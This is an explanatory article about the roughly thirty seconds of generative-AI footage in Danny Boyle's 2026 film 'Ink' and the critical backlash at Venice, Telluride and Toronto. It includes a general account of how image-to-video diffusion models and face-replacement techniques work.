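# AI footage in Danny Boyle's film "Ink" and the backlash of September 2026

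## What is "Ink", and what does "AI footage" mean here?

*Ink* is a drama film by the British director Danny Boyle about the relaunch of the newspaper The Sun under Rupert Murdoch in 1969. It opened the Venice Film Festival on 2 September 2026. About 30 seconds of it was made with generative AI, which is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from patterns learned from many examples. Within days, this footage had started an argument about effects artists' jobs and about what a film may do with pictures of real people. Netflix did not make the film, although many of the headlines suggested it did.

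### The film

James Graham adapted the screenplay from his 2017 stage play. Jack O'Connell plays Larry Lamb, the editor, and Guy Pearce plays Murdoch, then an Australian newspaper owner in his thirties. Claire Foy plays a reporter, Jules Davies. When Murdoch bought The Sun, it was selling badly and few people expected it to last.

*If It Bleeds, It Leads*, by the critic Martin Tsai, gives the fullest account of the plot. In Tsai's telling, Murdoch takes Lamb to dinner in London in October 1969 and offers him the paper. Lamb, the Daily Mail's northern editor in Manchester, still resents his former employer, the Daily Mirror, for overlooking him. He recruits journalists whom the rest of Fleet Street undervalues, tries to win over Davies (an old colleague with whom he is having an affair), and fills the pages with boxing, television, horoscopes, crime and topless women. Kidnappers then abduct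 Muriel McKay, the wife of Murdoch's deputy, mistaking her for Murdoch's wife. Lamb's coverage endangers the investigation and raises circulation. Even Murdoch seems to think Lamb has crossed a line, and posts him to Australia.

The film depicts real people and a real kidnapping. In *It's just so bloody British*, an interview by Luke Georgiades published around the time of the Venice premiere, Boyle said the film is a true story, though it carries no "true story" label. He also agreed that film-making and tabloid journalism have a lot in common, listing "the techniques, the manipulation, the complicity". AI-generated images are therefore a more sensitive matter here than they would be in a fantasy film, because the events are real and the audience knows the story is about people who bend facts to hold an audience.

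The film also mixes many kinds of image. Tsai describes an opening in which stippled illustrations and newspaper type give way to the filmed world. Criterion's *Danny Boyle's Ink*, a round-up of reviews, quotes the New York Times critic Beatrice Loayza on the film's "energetic bits of grainy archival footage". A closing montage runs from Lamb and Murdoch to Fox News and Facebook. Viewers might not notice a few seconds of generated footage in such a film, but it can also stand out. In *Ink*, a largely hostile review from Venice, Hicks (2026) complained of "a jarring AI-generated Margaret Thatcher" just before a late flash-forward.

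### Who made it, and when Netflix came in

The British Council's *Ink*, an entry in its database of British films, lists the film as a US/UK production by House Productions, Media Res, Decibel Films and StudioCanal. Boyle produced it with Tessa Ross, Tracey Seaward and Michael Ellenberg. The film was hard to finance. Boyle told Georgiades that people kept asking why anyone would make a film about The Sun, and that the success of his previous film, *28 Years Later*, had probably helped him raise money from the French-owned StudioCanal.

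Boyle shot *Ink* in Britain in the autumn of 2025. When StudioCanal released the first still that November, the film blogger Jordan Ruimy noted in *First Look* (2025) that the film had no American distributor yet. The Venice festival named *Ink* as its opening film on 16 July 2026, and news of the Netflix purchase came a day later, according to Svoboda's *Netflix : acquisition des droits US et Amérique latine de "Ink"* (2026) in the French trade paper Satellifacts. Netflix bought the right to release the film in the United States and Latin America, as *Danny Boyle Thriller 'Ink' Lands at Netflix Ahead of Venice Debut* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reported. Netflix's announcement, which Awards Radar's *Netflix Acquires Danny Boyle’s ‘Ink’* (2026) reprinted in part, credits *Ink* as "a STUDIOCANAL, Media Res and House Productions film".

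The decision to use AI most likely belonged to Boyle and the companies that produced the film, not to Netflix. Netflix bought the film about nine months after filming began, when it was far enough along for Venice to have chosen it. Effects work often runs late, so somebody may have finished a shot or two in the seven weeks between the purchase and the premiere. Much of the September coverage blurred Netflix's role. The headline of GamesRadar+'s *28 Days Later director Danny Boyle admits using "about 30 seconds"*, for instance, describes the film as "his upcoming Netflix movie", and a reader could easily conclude that Netflix had ordered the AI shots, or at least that its house rules covered them.

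StudioCanal handled worldwide sales and is releasing the film in cinemas in Britain, much of Europe, Australia and New Zealand, according to Dark Horizons' *Netflix Acquires Danny Boyle’s “Ink”*. Film Stories' *Ink* gives the British date as 8 January 2027. In the United States, the film opens in selected cinemas on 11 December 2026 and reaches Netflix on 8 January 2027, the same day as in Latin America. DiLillo (2026) published the American dates on Netflix's own site on the day of the premiere, in *Ink Prints the Legend of Larry Lamb and Rupert Murdoch*. The row did not change them, and a trailer released on 10 November still listed December for cinemas and January for Netflix, as Taylor (2026) reported in *Danny Boyle’s ‘Ink’ Trailer Sees Jack O’Connell and Guy Pearce Originate Tabloid*.

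The whole dispute took place before the film's general release. Festival audiences and critics had seen the shots in context, but almost everyone else was arguing from a description of them.

### Boyle and his cameras

Boyle, born in Lancashire in 1956, made his name with *Shallow Grave* (1994) and *Trainspotting* (1996), and won the Academy Award for best director for *Slumdog Millionaire* (2008). For much of his career, he has shot on equipment that other directors of his standing would have avoided.

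Boyle shot the horror film *28 Days Later* (2002) on Canon XL-1s, which were cheap camcorders. According to Filmmaker Magazine, it was one of the first widely released features shot on digital cameras. He shot *Steve Jobs* (2015) on two kinds of film stock and a digital camera to give each period of the story its own texture. For *28 Years Later* (2025), the sequel to *28 Days Later*, he used the iPhone 15 Pro. Imaging Resource's *28 Years Later was Apparently Shot on the iPhone 15* (2024) treats these choices as part of a long interest in how the recording device affects the look of a period. Alwin Küchler, the cinematographer of *Steve Jobs*, also shot *Ink*.

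Generative AI differs from the cheap camcorder and the iPhone in that it can produce images without filming anything. Boyle's own remarks nevertheless suggest that the AI shots continue his habit of trying new tools. Before the premiere he told Georgiades that AI is "a tool, regardless of what bandwagon you're on", though he also spoke of "huge dangers".

### Filmed, built and generated

Filmed footage is a record of something that was in front of a camera. Light from the subject passes through a lens and leaves a trace on film or a sensor, usually 24 or more times a second. A phone clip of a dog catching a ball, for example, records a real catch, even if the clip is shaky and the owner has cut out the dog's misses.

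Computer-generated imagery, or CGI, is made from digital models that artists build and can adjust. To make a dog, artists model its body, give it a digital skeleton so that it can bend, cover it in fur, pose it through each movement and light it to match the scene around it. The computer then works out what a camera would see. Software also fills in much of the detail, such as the position of each hair, according to rules that the artists set. If the director dislikes the tail, an animator can change it without altering the rest of the dog.

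With generative AI, nobody builds the dog. A company trains a program on an enormous number of pictures and clips, called the training data, and the program learns regularities such as how fur tends to catch the light. A user then supplies a written description or a picture, and the program produces an image or a clip that fits. Many people have seen this in apps that turn a scanned portrait of a great-grandmother into a few seconds of video in which she blinks and begins to smile. No one sculpted her head, and the single photograph contains no information about how she moved, so the smile is a plausible guess based on other people's faces in the training data. Someone who dislikes the smile can ask for another, but the face may also change slightly, although newer tools allow finer control.

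"AI footage" has come to mean moving pictures that a generative program produced and no camera recorded. The phrase is slightly odd, since "footage" used to mean a length of exposed film. The animated great-grandmother is a borderline case because a camera recorded the first frame.

The boundary between CGI and generative AI is even harder to draw. Both count as visual effects, or VFX, the film industry's term for images that artists create or alter after filming with any kind of software. Boyle relied on this when he described AI "just as part of the VFX toolbox", in remarks that GamesRadar+ reprinted. He also said that he had tried for years to use CG animals and now found AI "very, very good" at making them. A director who wants an animal on screen can use either CGI or generative AI to create it.

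Effects studios also mix the two. In the last step of CGI, the computer calculates how light bounces around the digital scene. A thorough calculation can take hours for a single frame, so studios commonly run a quick one, which leaves the picture speckled, and let a trained program clean up the speckles. The program, which learned from examples, fills in detail that was never calculated, yet hardly anyone would call the result AI footage. The word "AI" doesn't clearly separate the two either. The makers of Massive, the software behind the battle crowds in *The Lord of the Rings*, were advertising it as artificial intelligence more than twenty years ago, and those crowds are CGI by any ordinary definition.

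Other productions start with handmade work and use a generative program to change how it looks. For one short film, animators and Google DeepMind researchers built custom AI models that turn hand-crafted art into "living paintings", according to the Sundance Institute's *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. The institute adds that the artists kept "total creative control", though this is the language of an event listing and deserves some caution. *Ancestra*, another short film involving DeepMind, combines live action with generative AI, according to the institute's *The Poetry of the Prompt*. There seems to be no agreed point at which a shot like this counts as the machine's work rather than an artist's.

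Any count of AI seconds therefore depends on what the person counting includes as AI. Boyle's figure presumably covers the shots in which a generative program made what the audience sees. A broader count that included every machine-learning tool an effects artist might use to clean up a frame could well be higher, for *Ink* and for most other recent films with effects.

The blurred line between CGI and generative AI matters less to the debate than one might expect, because the objections do not all depend on the same distinction. People worried about employment care whether artists built the image or a program supplied it, so they have reason to treat CGI and generative AI differently. For people worried about truth, the difference is mostly irrelevant, since neither a CGI Thatcher nor a generated one would be a record of the real Thatcher. Objections to the training data apply to generative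 AI but barely to traditional CGI.

### The event

The credits of *Ink* disclose the use of generative AI. In an interview at the Telluride festival, Boyle confirmed "about 30 seconds of it" and mentioned old photographs set in motion and some mice (Murphy, *Danny Boyle Used AI for New Film 'Ink'*, 5 September 2026). He called AI a very useful tool "provided you use it respectfully", and said film-makers should pay any actors they replace with it. Critics in the press attacked both the shots and his defence, and people at a screening in Toronto jeered.

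## What in the film was made with AI, and how is it done?

Boyle has said that *Ink* uses generative AI to make old photographs move and to create mice in the newsroom. Critics noticed another use, a brief appearance by Margaret Thatcher, which he doesn't mention in his widely quoted remarks. Nobody connected with the film seems to have published a list of the AI shots, so this account relies on Boyle's off-the-cuff answers and what reviewers saw on screen.

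### The photographs and the mice

According to Murphy, Boyle told Vanity Fair at Telluride that the film-makers "animate a couple of old photographs", and he compared the effect to clips people will have seen online. He did not say who is in the photographs. According to Dark Horizons' *Boyle Confirms AI Maggie Thatcher In "Ink"*, reviewers recognised the Kray twins, the brothers who ran a criminal gang in London's East End in the 1950s and 1960s. Martin (2026), in *INK Review*, counted two photographs of the twins. The twins appear in a cutaway, apparently because they may have given Lamb the scar on his face.

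BNN Bloomberg's *Director Danny Boyle defends use of AI in new film 'Ink'* (2026), a Canadian Press report from Toronto, places the photographs in a montage. A cutaway to two photographs could be called a short montage, so both descriptions probably refer to the same few seconds. But the film also has a longer montage at the end, which may contain another moving photograph.

Boyle told Vanity Fair, in comments reprinted by GamesRadar+, that the mice "run around the Sun newsroom". He explained them by recalling *28 Days Later*, which opens with chimpanzees in a laboratory. He used real chimpanzees, and the animal rights organisation PETA wrote to tell him never to do it again, which he said he never had.

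The story explains why Boyle didn't want live mice, but not why he preferred AI to CGI, which he says he had used to solve the problem for more than twenty years. His reason seems to be that AI now does animals very well. When an audience member in Toronto asked about the AI, he did not say why the film had needed it, according to BNN Bloomberg.

At least one viewer, Zee (2026), had forgotten the earlier reports about AI by the time of the Toronto screening and "didn't really notice" it while watching (*Ink Review (TIFF 2026)*). Zee also calls the animals rats, presumably by mistake. One person's experience is weak evidence, but small animals scurrying through a busy, fast-cut scene are probably easy to miss.

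### Margaret Thatcher

Thatcher was a Conservative politician in her mid-forties when Murdoch relaunched The Sun. She became prime minister in 1979 with the paper's support, which is presumably why she appears in a film about its influence.

According to *Na festiwalu w Toronto Danny Boyle został mocno skrytykowany* (Piwoński, 2026), she is on screen for only a few seconds, and people at the Venice screening remarked on how she looked, including Hicks, who found her jarring. Martin, who gives the fullest description, says she visits the dreams of an exhausted Lamb. He calls the shot a "deepfake", meaning AI-made or AI-altered footage that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. He adds that an impersonator and stand-in provided the voice and "on-set reference", but his wording doesn't make clear whether one person did both jobs. A stand-in is a performer filmed on set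 so that another face or figure can take their place.

The accounts conflict over what Boyle has admitted. According to the Dark Horizons headline, he confirmed an AI Thatcher, but none of the quotes beneath it mention her. The article groups her with the Krays as an old image that the film reanimates. If that is right, she could be in one of Boyle's "couple of old photographs", and his list would be complete. Martin's description suggests otherwise, because animating a photograph doesn't require a stand-in or an impersonator. His account deserves more weight because it is more specific and comes from a review of the film, although he doesn't say how he knows about the stand-in.

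It is also unclear whether the 30 seconds include Thatcher. Boyle may just have forgotten to mention her. He brought up the mice with "Oh, and there's some mice", which sounds as if he was remembering things as he talked. BNN Bloomberg reported him saying in Toronto that the film-makers would always hire actors when they planned to use some AI. He may well have been thinking of Thatcher, since neither the mice nor the photographs would obviously call for an actor.

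The production may instead have put her in another category. Film Stories' *20 films that have used Artificial Intelligence, and how* separates machine learning for face replacement from generative AI. It describes the first as increasingly common among effects studios and called the second uncommon when it compiled the list. If Boyle made the same distinction, he could have given an honest figure for generative AI that left out a face replacement. Nothing he has said settles the question, but "about 30 seconds" was most likely a rough total for everything, quoted from memory.

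### Thirty seconds in proportion

The Venice festival's page on *Ink* gives a running time of 116 minutes, so the 30 seconds of AI shots make up about 0.4% of the film. If the Thatcher shot is not included in those 30 seconds and lasts five seconds, the share rises to 0.5%.

Counting frames means classing each one as either AI or not, which works better for the animated photographs, which may fill the whole screen, than for the mice. A mouse crossing a newsroom might cover 1% of the screen, so ten seconds of it, at 24 frames per second, would add up to only 2.4 full frames of generated picture. The reaction to Thatcher's few seconds suggests that screen time is also a poor guide to how much a shot stands out.

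Boyle's quoted remarks and the reviews don't name the program used to make the shots or the effects company. The festival page credits the visual effects to Jake Green and Sean Power but doesn't list a company or which shots they handled. The film's closing credits may name the company, since films usually list their effects companies there.

### From a still to a clip

Boyle's comparison with online clips suggests an image-to-video model, a program that generates a moving clip from one still picture. The companies that sell the best-known tools publish little about how they work, but the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download its model Wan and described it in *Wan: Open and Advanced Large-Scale Video Generative Models* (2025). The figures below are for the 2025 model at its lower resolution. They are only an illustration, as there is no sign that anyone used Wan on *Ink*.

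Suppose an editor has a press photograph of a man in a dark suit and wants a five-second clip of the man turning his head slightly. The editor gives the program the photograph and a prompt, which is a line of text describing the movement.

Wan produces 81 frames for this, at 16 frames a second. Each frame is 832 pixels wide and 480 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. That comes to about 97 million numbers, too many to process directly, so Wan works on a compressed version. A separate network, trained for the purpose, turns each block of eight by eight pixels across four frames into 16 numbers. It compresses the opening frame separately because that frame is the photograph. The compressed clip has 21 slices of time, each 104 blocks wide and 60 high. That makes about 2.1 million numbers, roughly a forty-sixth of the original.

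The clip starts as noise: 2.1 million random numbers, which would look like static on an untuned television. Wan belongs to the family of diffusion models, which make an image or clip by removing noise from a random start in many small steps. (Its developers use a variant called flow matching.)

The model learns to do this from real clips. During training, the developers' software compresses a clip, mixes it with noise and has the network predict the direction from the noise to the clip. For example, if one number in the compressed clip is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, an even mixture is 0.2 and the correct prediction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. The software then adjusts the network to reduce its error. After training on billions of images and videos, the network can estimate the direction well even when the noise has not been mixed with a real clip.

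To get a clip that matches the photograph, rather than just any plausible clip, Wan builds a dummy clip with the photograph as its first frame and 80 blank frames after it. It compresses this dummy and places it alongside the noise, with a marker showing which frame is given and which ones the network has to fill in. The network receives the photograph in this form at every step. It also receives numerical summaries of the photograph's content and of the prompt.

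The prompt usually needs some extra force, which comes from a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it. The program then combines them:

v = v₀ + s × (v₁ − v₀)

Here v₁ is the predicted direction with the prompt, v₀ is the direction without it, and s is a strength the user can set. In practice, Wan computes v₀ with a standard list of things to avoid, such as blurred detail. Both predictions use the photograph, so the difference between them shows the effect of the words. The result is v₁ when s = 1, and a larger s exaggerates the difference.

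Wan's published code sets s to 5 by default. If one of the 2.1 million numbers is at 0.40, and the network predicts a direction of 0.30 with the prompt and 0.20 without it, the guided direction is 0.20 + 5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.70. The code takes 40 steps by default. If they were equal, this one would move the number by 0.70 ÷ 40 = 0.0175, to 0.4175. Wan's steps are unequal, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. The program does this for every number in the compressed clip at each of the 40 steps. Each step runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, which makes 80 runs in total.

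If s is too low, the man may hardly turn his head, and if it is too high, the colours tend to become harsh and the movement forced.

### Keeping the face the same

If a program made each frame separately, the man's nose would change slightly 16 times a second. Wan avoids most of this by working on all 21 slices of time together. It divides them into 32,760 small patches, and each layer of the network can update every patch using information from all the others, earlier or later. The man's left eye can therefore look consistent from the beginning of the clip to the end.

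This takes a lot of computation, because a five-second clip has more than a billion pairs of patches, and a clip twice as long has nearly four times as many. That is one reason why image-to-video tools have tended to produce short clips, and why faces can drift when a user strings several clips together. Making a photograph move for a few seconds of a film is something these models do comparatively well.

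After the last step, the second half of the compression network turns the 2.1 million numbers back into 81 frames. The editor might run the whole process a dozen times, each time with different random noise, and keep one of the resulting head turns.

The clip still isn't ready for a cinema. At 24 frames a second, its 81 frames last only 3.4 seconds, so an artist has to create in-between frames to keep the original speed. The clip also needs enlarging, because a standard digital cinema picture is up to 2,048 pixels wide, or 4,096 in the larger format. Compression tends to smear the grain in old photographs, so an artist may remove what is left and add fresh grain. The artist then composites the clip, layering it with any other elements in the shot, such as a border or a newspaper page. Finally, a colourist grades it, adjusting colour and contrast to match the shots on either side. Commercial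 tools in 2026 produce sharper pictures than this, but this kind of finishing work is still normal.

### What the model has to invent

The photograph supplies one frame out of 81. Everything in the other 80 that differs from it is a guess.

Some of the guesses are about things that were present but hidden from the camera. If the man faces slightly to the left, the photograph may show only one of his ears. When he turns, the model has to generate the other ear, the far side of his jaw and whatever was behind his head. If his lips part, it has to generate his teeth. It bases all this on the faces and rooms in its training data. The result may be convincing but wrong, and no one could spot the mistake by checking the photograph.

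Movement is even harder to infer from a photograph. A blurred hand might hint at a gesture, but a posed portrait doesn't show how quickly its subject moved or how he held his head when he listened. Television footage of the real Krays survives, so somebody could compare the generated twins with the originals, but the model can't make that comparison. Even if its training data included a few clips of the Krays, it would not necessarily connect them with the photograph, let alone keep Ronnie's mannerisms separate from Reggie's.

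How much of the footage is invented depends on what the user asks for. A blink and a slow drift of the camera reveal little that was hidden, but a man who stands up and walks away is almost entirely made up after the first second. The accuracy of such movement is a separate question from whether audiences are likely to take it for a record of the real person.

The mice are a different sort of invention, since there was probably no particular mouse to depict accurately. An artist could generate mice against a plain background, cut them out and layer them over the filmed newsroom. The artist could also give a model the filmed shot and ask it to add mice. The model may also subtly redraw the desks and actors, so a careful artist would keep only the area around each mouse, including its shadow, and restore the original picture everywhere else. Boyle's remarks fit either method.

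### Replacing a face

The problem with a stand-in is nearly the reverse of the problem with photographs. The camera records a real performance, including its timing, head movements and lighting, and software replaces the stand-in's face with someone else's.

One common method goes back to the amateur deepfakes that spread online in 2017. It uses a network called an encoder, which reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, and two decoders, which turn such lists back into faces. For a shot like the one in *Ink*, artists would gather many frames of the stand-in and many pictures of Thatcher. They would then train the encoder, E, together with one decoder for each woman:

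D_standin(E(picture of the stand-in)) ≈ the same picture of the stand-in

D_Thatcher(E(picture of Thatcher)) ≈ the same picture of Thatcher

Both decoders depend on the same encoder, so the encoder tends to record what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the angle of the head, the shape of the mouth and the direction of the light. The features that make each face distinctive end up mostly in its own decoder. Once training is over, the artists make a deliberate mismatch:

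D_Thatcher(E(picture of the stand-in))

For every frame, the software produces Thatcher's face with the stand-in's expression. The artists fit this face over the stand-in's, blend the edges, match the skin tone and repair faulty frames. In the basic version of the method, the hair, neck, hands and outline of the head are still the stand-in's, so it helps a lot to cast someone of the right build.

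The pictures of Thatcher matter at least as much. The model can only do well with angles and expressions that appear often enough in them, and politicians' archives are full of speeches and interviews shot from the front. Age is another difficulty, because most of the footage of Thatcher dates from after 1979, when she was in her fifties and sixties, while in 1970 she was 44. A dream can show her at any age, but artists who wanted the younger woman would have had much less footage to work with.

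Newer systems can replace the whole figure. They use a video of the stand-in to guide the movement and a still of the target to guide the appearance, and generate the person from scratch, much as an image-to-video model does. Alibaba's Wan team released a version of its model for this in September 2025.

Martin's phrase "on-set reference" would fit either approach, because reference in effects work is material that artists film to match and sometimes discard. The stand-in's body may be on screen under a new face, or the artists and software may have used her only as a guide to where Thatcher should be and how the light should fall on her. Martin credits the voice to the impersonator but doesn't say whether anyone altered the recording.

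### Doing it without generative AI

Film-makers could do all of these shots before image-to-video models existed, and the older methods are still in use.

To animate a photograph, an artist usually cuts out the figures and places them on separate layers at different distances from a virtual camera. The artist also paints in the background that the figures hid. When the virtual camera moves, the near layers slide past the far ones, and the picture seems to have depth. The documentary *The Kid Stays in the Picture* (2002) made the look popular. An artist can also stretch parts of the picture to suggest breathing, or wrap the photograph around a digital model of a head and turn it a few degrees. The artist still has to invent the hidden ear, but does so by hand and can look at other photographs of the same man first.

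These methods work well for small movements but not for large ones, because a photograph soon looks rubbery when stretched. To show the Krays laughing or walking, the production would have needed full digital doubles, or footage of two actors in the same pose, treated to look like an old photograph. It could also have left the pictures still, as many films about the 1960s have done.

The mice are routine work for CGI artists, who put a talking mouse in the lead role of *Stuart Little* in 1999. With CGI, the crew films the newsroom without mice, and software then works out how the camera moved so that a digital mouse appears to stay on the real floor. Artists build and animate the mouse and add its shadow. Most of the labour goes into the first mouse, which they can reuse in other shots. Generative AI has the advantage when a film needs only a few seconds of mice, because nobody has to build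 one first. That saving also raises the question of whether artists lost work.

For Thatcher, the production could have started from archive film. In *Forrest Gump* (1994), Tom Hanks's character meets President Kennedy, who had died in 1963. The effects artists inserted Hanks into old newsreel footage and altered Kennedy's mouth to fit new lines. But the pose, camera angle and light in archive film are already fixed, which would be awkward for a dream that has to match a set.

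The simplest method is to cast an actor. Meryl Streep won an Academy Award for playing Thatcher, with the help of make-up, in *The Iron Lady* (2011), and *Ink* uses actors for Murdoch and Lamb. If Martin is right, the production already had an impersonator for Thatcher's voice and a stand-in for her on set.

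## How did the AI use become public, and who objected?

The people who made *Ink* disclosed the AI themselves. Jordan Farley of GamesRadar+ reported on 7 September 2026 that the film's credits mention generative AI. No report seems to quote the credit, so it is unclear whether it names particular shots or only the technology. Farley thought it had already caused "something of a stir", but most of the coverage stems from an interview Boyle gave a few days after the premiere.

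### Venice

Boyle's first remarks about AI at the festivals were about newspapers. *Ink* premiered on Wednesday 2 September in the Sala Grande, the cinema named in La Biennale di Venezia's *Danny Boyle’s Ink is the Opening Film of the Biennale Cinema 2026* (2026). At a press conference earlier that day, someone asked Boyle whether the printed press would survive the growth of AI and digital media, according to Soap Central's *Danny Boyle warns AI could replace journalists* (2026).

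According to the trade magazine Screen Daily, he answered that journalism was "one of the great uprights of any civilisation" and warned that technology companies would be able to replace reporters with a cheaper, more efficient AI journalist. He doubted that such a journalist would "speak truth to that power that's created it". He thought teachers were at risk too, and said "it's insane what we're doing". He hoped *Ink* would make people ask where this was heading.

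Boyle was worried about more than lost wages. Even if a newspaper generously compensated the reporters it sacked, its readers would still get news written by a machine owned by one of the companies that most need scrutiny. Three days later, Boyle defended AI in films, with payment as his only concrete condition.

Nobody seems to have asked him that day about the AI in *Ink*, although some critics had already seen the film. Yasmine Kandil's review, for example, is time-stamped 11:01 that morning. Boyle didn't bring it up either. He had been asked about the future of newspapers, and half a minute of effects work is not an obvious thing to mention in reply, though the omission can look evasive in hindsight.

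The earliest published mention of the AI may be the hostile review by Rafa Sales Ross that called Thatcher "jarring". The British film magazine Little White Lies published it on the day of the premiere. Ross states as fact that AI generated Thatcher but doesn't explain how they knew. They might have read the credits or judged from the footage.

The reviewer calls the shot "jarring" in brackets, in a sentence about a conversation between Murdoch and Lamb. The review is much more concerned with other faults, saying that the film lets Murdoch off, the script gives its women little to do except deliver lines about sex, and the style overwhelms the substance. "Jarring" describes how the shot looks, and nothing in the review suggests that using AI was wrong.

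Kandil (2026) didn't mention AI in *‘Ink’ Review*. She gave the film two and a half stars and devoted a passage to its technical blunders, including a rig of iPhones and the lens Boyle chose for the kidnapping scene. She probably would have included a bad AI shot if she had noticed one and minded it.

Dark Horizons reported that some reviewers had suspected AI before Boyle said anything, and Piwoński wrote that viewers in Venice had too, but neither said how many.

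### Telluride

Boyle took the film from Venice to the Telluride festival in Colorado, where Vanity Fair interviewed him on video and posted a clip on X. Murphy reported on the interview in the Hollywood trade publication TheWrap on 5 September.

Boyle confirmed the use of AI but didn't mention Thatcher, whom reviewers had already picked out. He played down the importance of his own opinion of the technology before giving it. "It matters what 20-year-olds think about it", he said, in the version that Dark Horizons printed. Boyle, who was 69, may have meant that people starting their careers will have to live with AI for much longer than he will. That is a reasonable point, though also a convenient one to make in an awkward interview. He doesn't seem to have said what he expects 20-year-olds to think.

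He himself thought AI was very useful if film-makers used it respectfully and paid any actors they replaced with what he called "AI embodiments". He compared this to how an animation project works.

He didn't define "respectfully", which could mean respect for the people in the photographs, the audience, the crew or all of them. The condition about pay is clearer, but it protects only actors. His critics soon noticed that it does nothing for an artist who might otherwise have animated the mice.

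This is mostly compatible with what Boyle had said in Venice, since someone can think that AI reporters would endanger democracy and that AI mice wouldn't. But part of his complaint about the AI journalist was that it would be cheaper and more efficient than a person, and an effects artist could make the same complaint about the mice. Boyle hasn't publicly explained why that complaint should count only against the journalist.

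The headlines grew harsher over the following week. TheWrap wrote neutrally that Boyle "used AI". Two days later GamesRadar+ described him as "admitting" it, and on 12 September the celebrity gossip site Radar Online wrote that critics had "slammed" him "after revealing" it. The words "admitting" and "revealing" unfairly suggest a secret, since the production had disclosed the use of AI in its credits.

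### The first complaints

Farley's article of 7 September is the earliest detailed criticism of Boyle by a named writer. He mainly asked why Boyle couldn't have hired a visual effects studio to animate the photographs and build the mice, and noted that Vanity Fair doesn't appear to have pressed Boyle on it. He also applied Boyle's condition that actors should be paid to the effects artists whom the AI replaced. He asked whether the production had paid them and wrote, "I'm betting not".

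Farley presents this as a guess, and he doesn't name any artist who lost work or cite anyone from the production. He was also a disappointed admirer, who called Boyle "trailblazing" and said that a third *28 Years Later* film full of generative AI might be "better left unmade". Boyle hasn't announced plans for such a film.

Farley predicted a backlash, writing that Boyle seemed unaware of the hornet's nest he was "about to stir up". The only objections in the article are Farley's own.

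The Radar Online story is weaker evidence. In *Danny Boyle Slammed After Revealing AI Use in His New Movie*, Tinney (2026) wrote that Boyle faced "savage criticism", but the only critic he quoted was an unnamed "film industry source". Readers can't tell whether this person was an effects artist, a publicist or a rival producer.

The source's comments are also fairly mild. The source said that nobody thought 30 seconds of AI footage made *Ink* an AI film, and that Boyle was not simply for or against the technology. They expected people to be disappointed, because audiences associate Boyle with human creativity and experiment. They also expected critics to ask why artists couldn't have made the images with established techniques, a question Farley had already asked.

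The anonymous source made one point that Farley hadn't, which was that opponents fear small uses like this will make AI normal in film-making. Pointing out how short the shots are does little to address that fear. The argument deserves an answer whoever made it, but the source can't be counted as another objector because they were mostly describing what other people thought or would think.

### Toronto

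The confrontation happened on Tuesday 15 September, after a screening at the Toronto International Film Festival. Boyle was on stage with Pearce and O'Connell, and a festival employee was moderating. Someone in the audience asked about the AI.

Piwoński reports Boyle's answer at greater length than the Canadian Press, though in Polish translation. Boyle repeated his figure of about 30 seconds and again described AI as one of the tools of visual effects. He said the film-makers tried to be very responsible and to make sure that no actor lost work. He called the wider question of AI's place in society "huge and complicated", as quoted by BNN Bloomberg, and said it was too big for that session.

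Reports of this answer tend to overstate it. The Canadian Press wrote that Boyle had been careful to think about potential job losses, but the words it quotes are only about actors. *Danny Boyle 'very responsible' about use of AI*, a Film-News.co.uk story, says he would never use the technology in place of an actor, but his quoted words don't go that far. At Telluride he had said that film-makers should pay the actors they replace, which assumes that replacing them is sometimes acceptable.

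The accounts also differ on how the audience reacted:

| Account | Jeers | The shout | End of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN Bloomberg (Canadian Press), 16 September | Yes, from "some in the audience" | Boyle should never use AI in his film again (a paraphrase) | The moderator ended it after the shout |
| Zee, 16 September | No mention | "I love you but never do that shit again" | The moderator ended it abruptly and thanked everyone for coming |
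| Piwoński, 16 September | No mention | "Never do that shit again" (in Polish) | The moderator ended it after the shout |
| Martin, 8 December | "Vitriol in the room" | No mention | The vitriol forced an early end |

Zee, who reviewed the film for the fan site GateCrashers, gives the best account of the shout, having been in the room and quoted the whole sentence. Piwoński relied on the film blog World of Reel. The Canadian Press paraphrase is consistent with Zee's wording, because news agencies usually avoid printing swear words.

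The shout began with "I love you", which makes it sound like a fan telling off a favourite director. Most people who read about it elsewhere would have got a version without those words, which sounds like plain abuse.

The Canadian Press reported jeers, and it is a careful agency that is very unlikely to have invented them. Zee doesn't mention any. That omission doesn't prove much, since Zee describes the whole exchange in a couple of sentences, but Zee would probably have mentioned a room in uproar. Most likely, a few people jeered and one person shouted. Nobody seems to have reported how many people were there or how many of them supported Boyle.

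The shout may not have been why the moderator ended the session. In all three September accounts, the session ended after the shout, but none includes an explanation from the festival. Festival discussions run to a timetable, so the moderator could have been about to finish anyway. By December, Martin was describing an "explosive" session that the organisers had to cut short, a more dramatic version than any of the September reports supports.

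In his answer at Toronto, Boyle told the audience that "we will need to go into it more", but he doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about the AI in *Ink* since.

### What the critics objected to

Zee's review came out the next day. Zee had thought the film "really, really good" when it ended, but changed their mind by the end of the discussion that followed. They praised the three leads, the music and the fast editing, and admired Boyle for working with small budgets and unusual methods.

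That admiration is why Zee found the AI "heartbreaking". They object that generative AI helps spread misinformation, which makes it a strange choice for a film about how the news went wrong. They call the tool "inherently flawed", but acknowledge that they didn't spot it on screen. They also thought Boyle "sort of avoided the question" in Toronto. Zee ends the review by asking where film-makers should draw the line, and doesn't claim to know.

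Martin's review for the website ScreenAnarchy appeared on 8 December, three days before the American cinema release. He also liked most of the film. He found the camerawork dizzying in a good way, and he thought the strong cast made it all the more disappointing to see Boyle "cut unnecessary corners". Martin asked whether the AI was worth getting angry about and answered "Categorically, yes".

Martin's reasons are nearly the reverse of Zee's. He noticed the shots and thought they were terrible. He called the cutaway to the Krays "naff" and wrote that it stops the film in its tracks, and he found the Thatcher deepfake "hilariously rubbish". His complaint about cut corners suggests he also minded the lack of effort, but most of his evidence is about the quality of the shots.

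Better AI footage would therefore satisfy only some of these critics. If the shots had been flawless, the Little White Lies reviewer would not have found them jarring, and Martin would have lost most of his examples. Zee's objection would be just as strong, or perhaps stronger, because a convincing fake misleads people more easily than a bad one. Farley's objection would also stand, because it concerns who made the pictures.

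### Who defended Boyle, and who kept quiet

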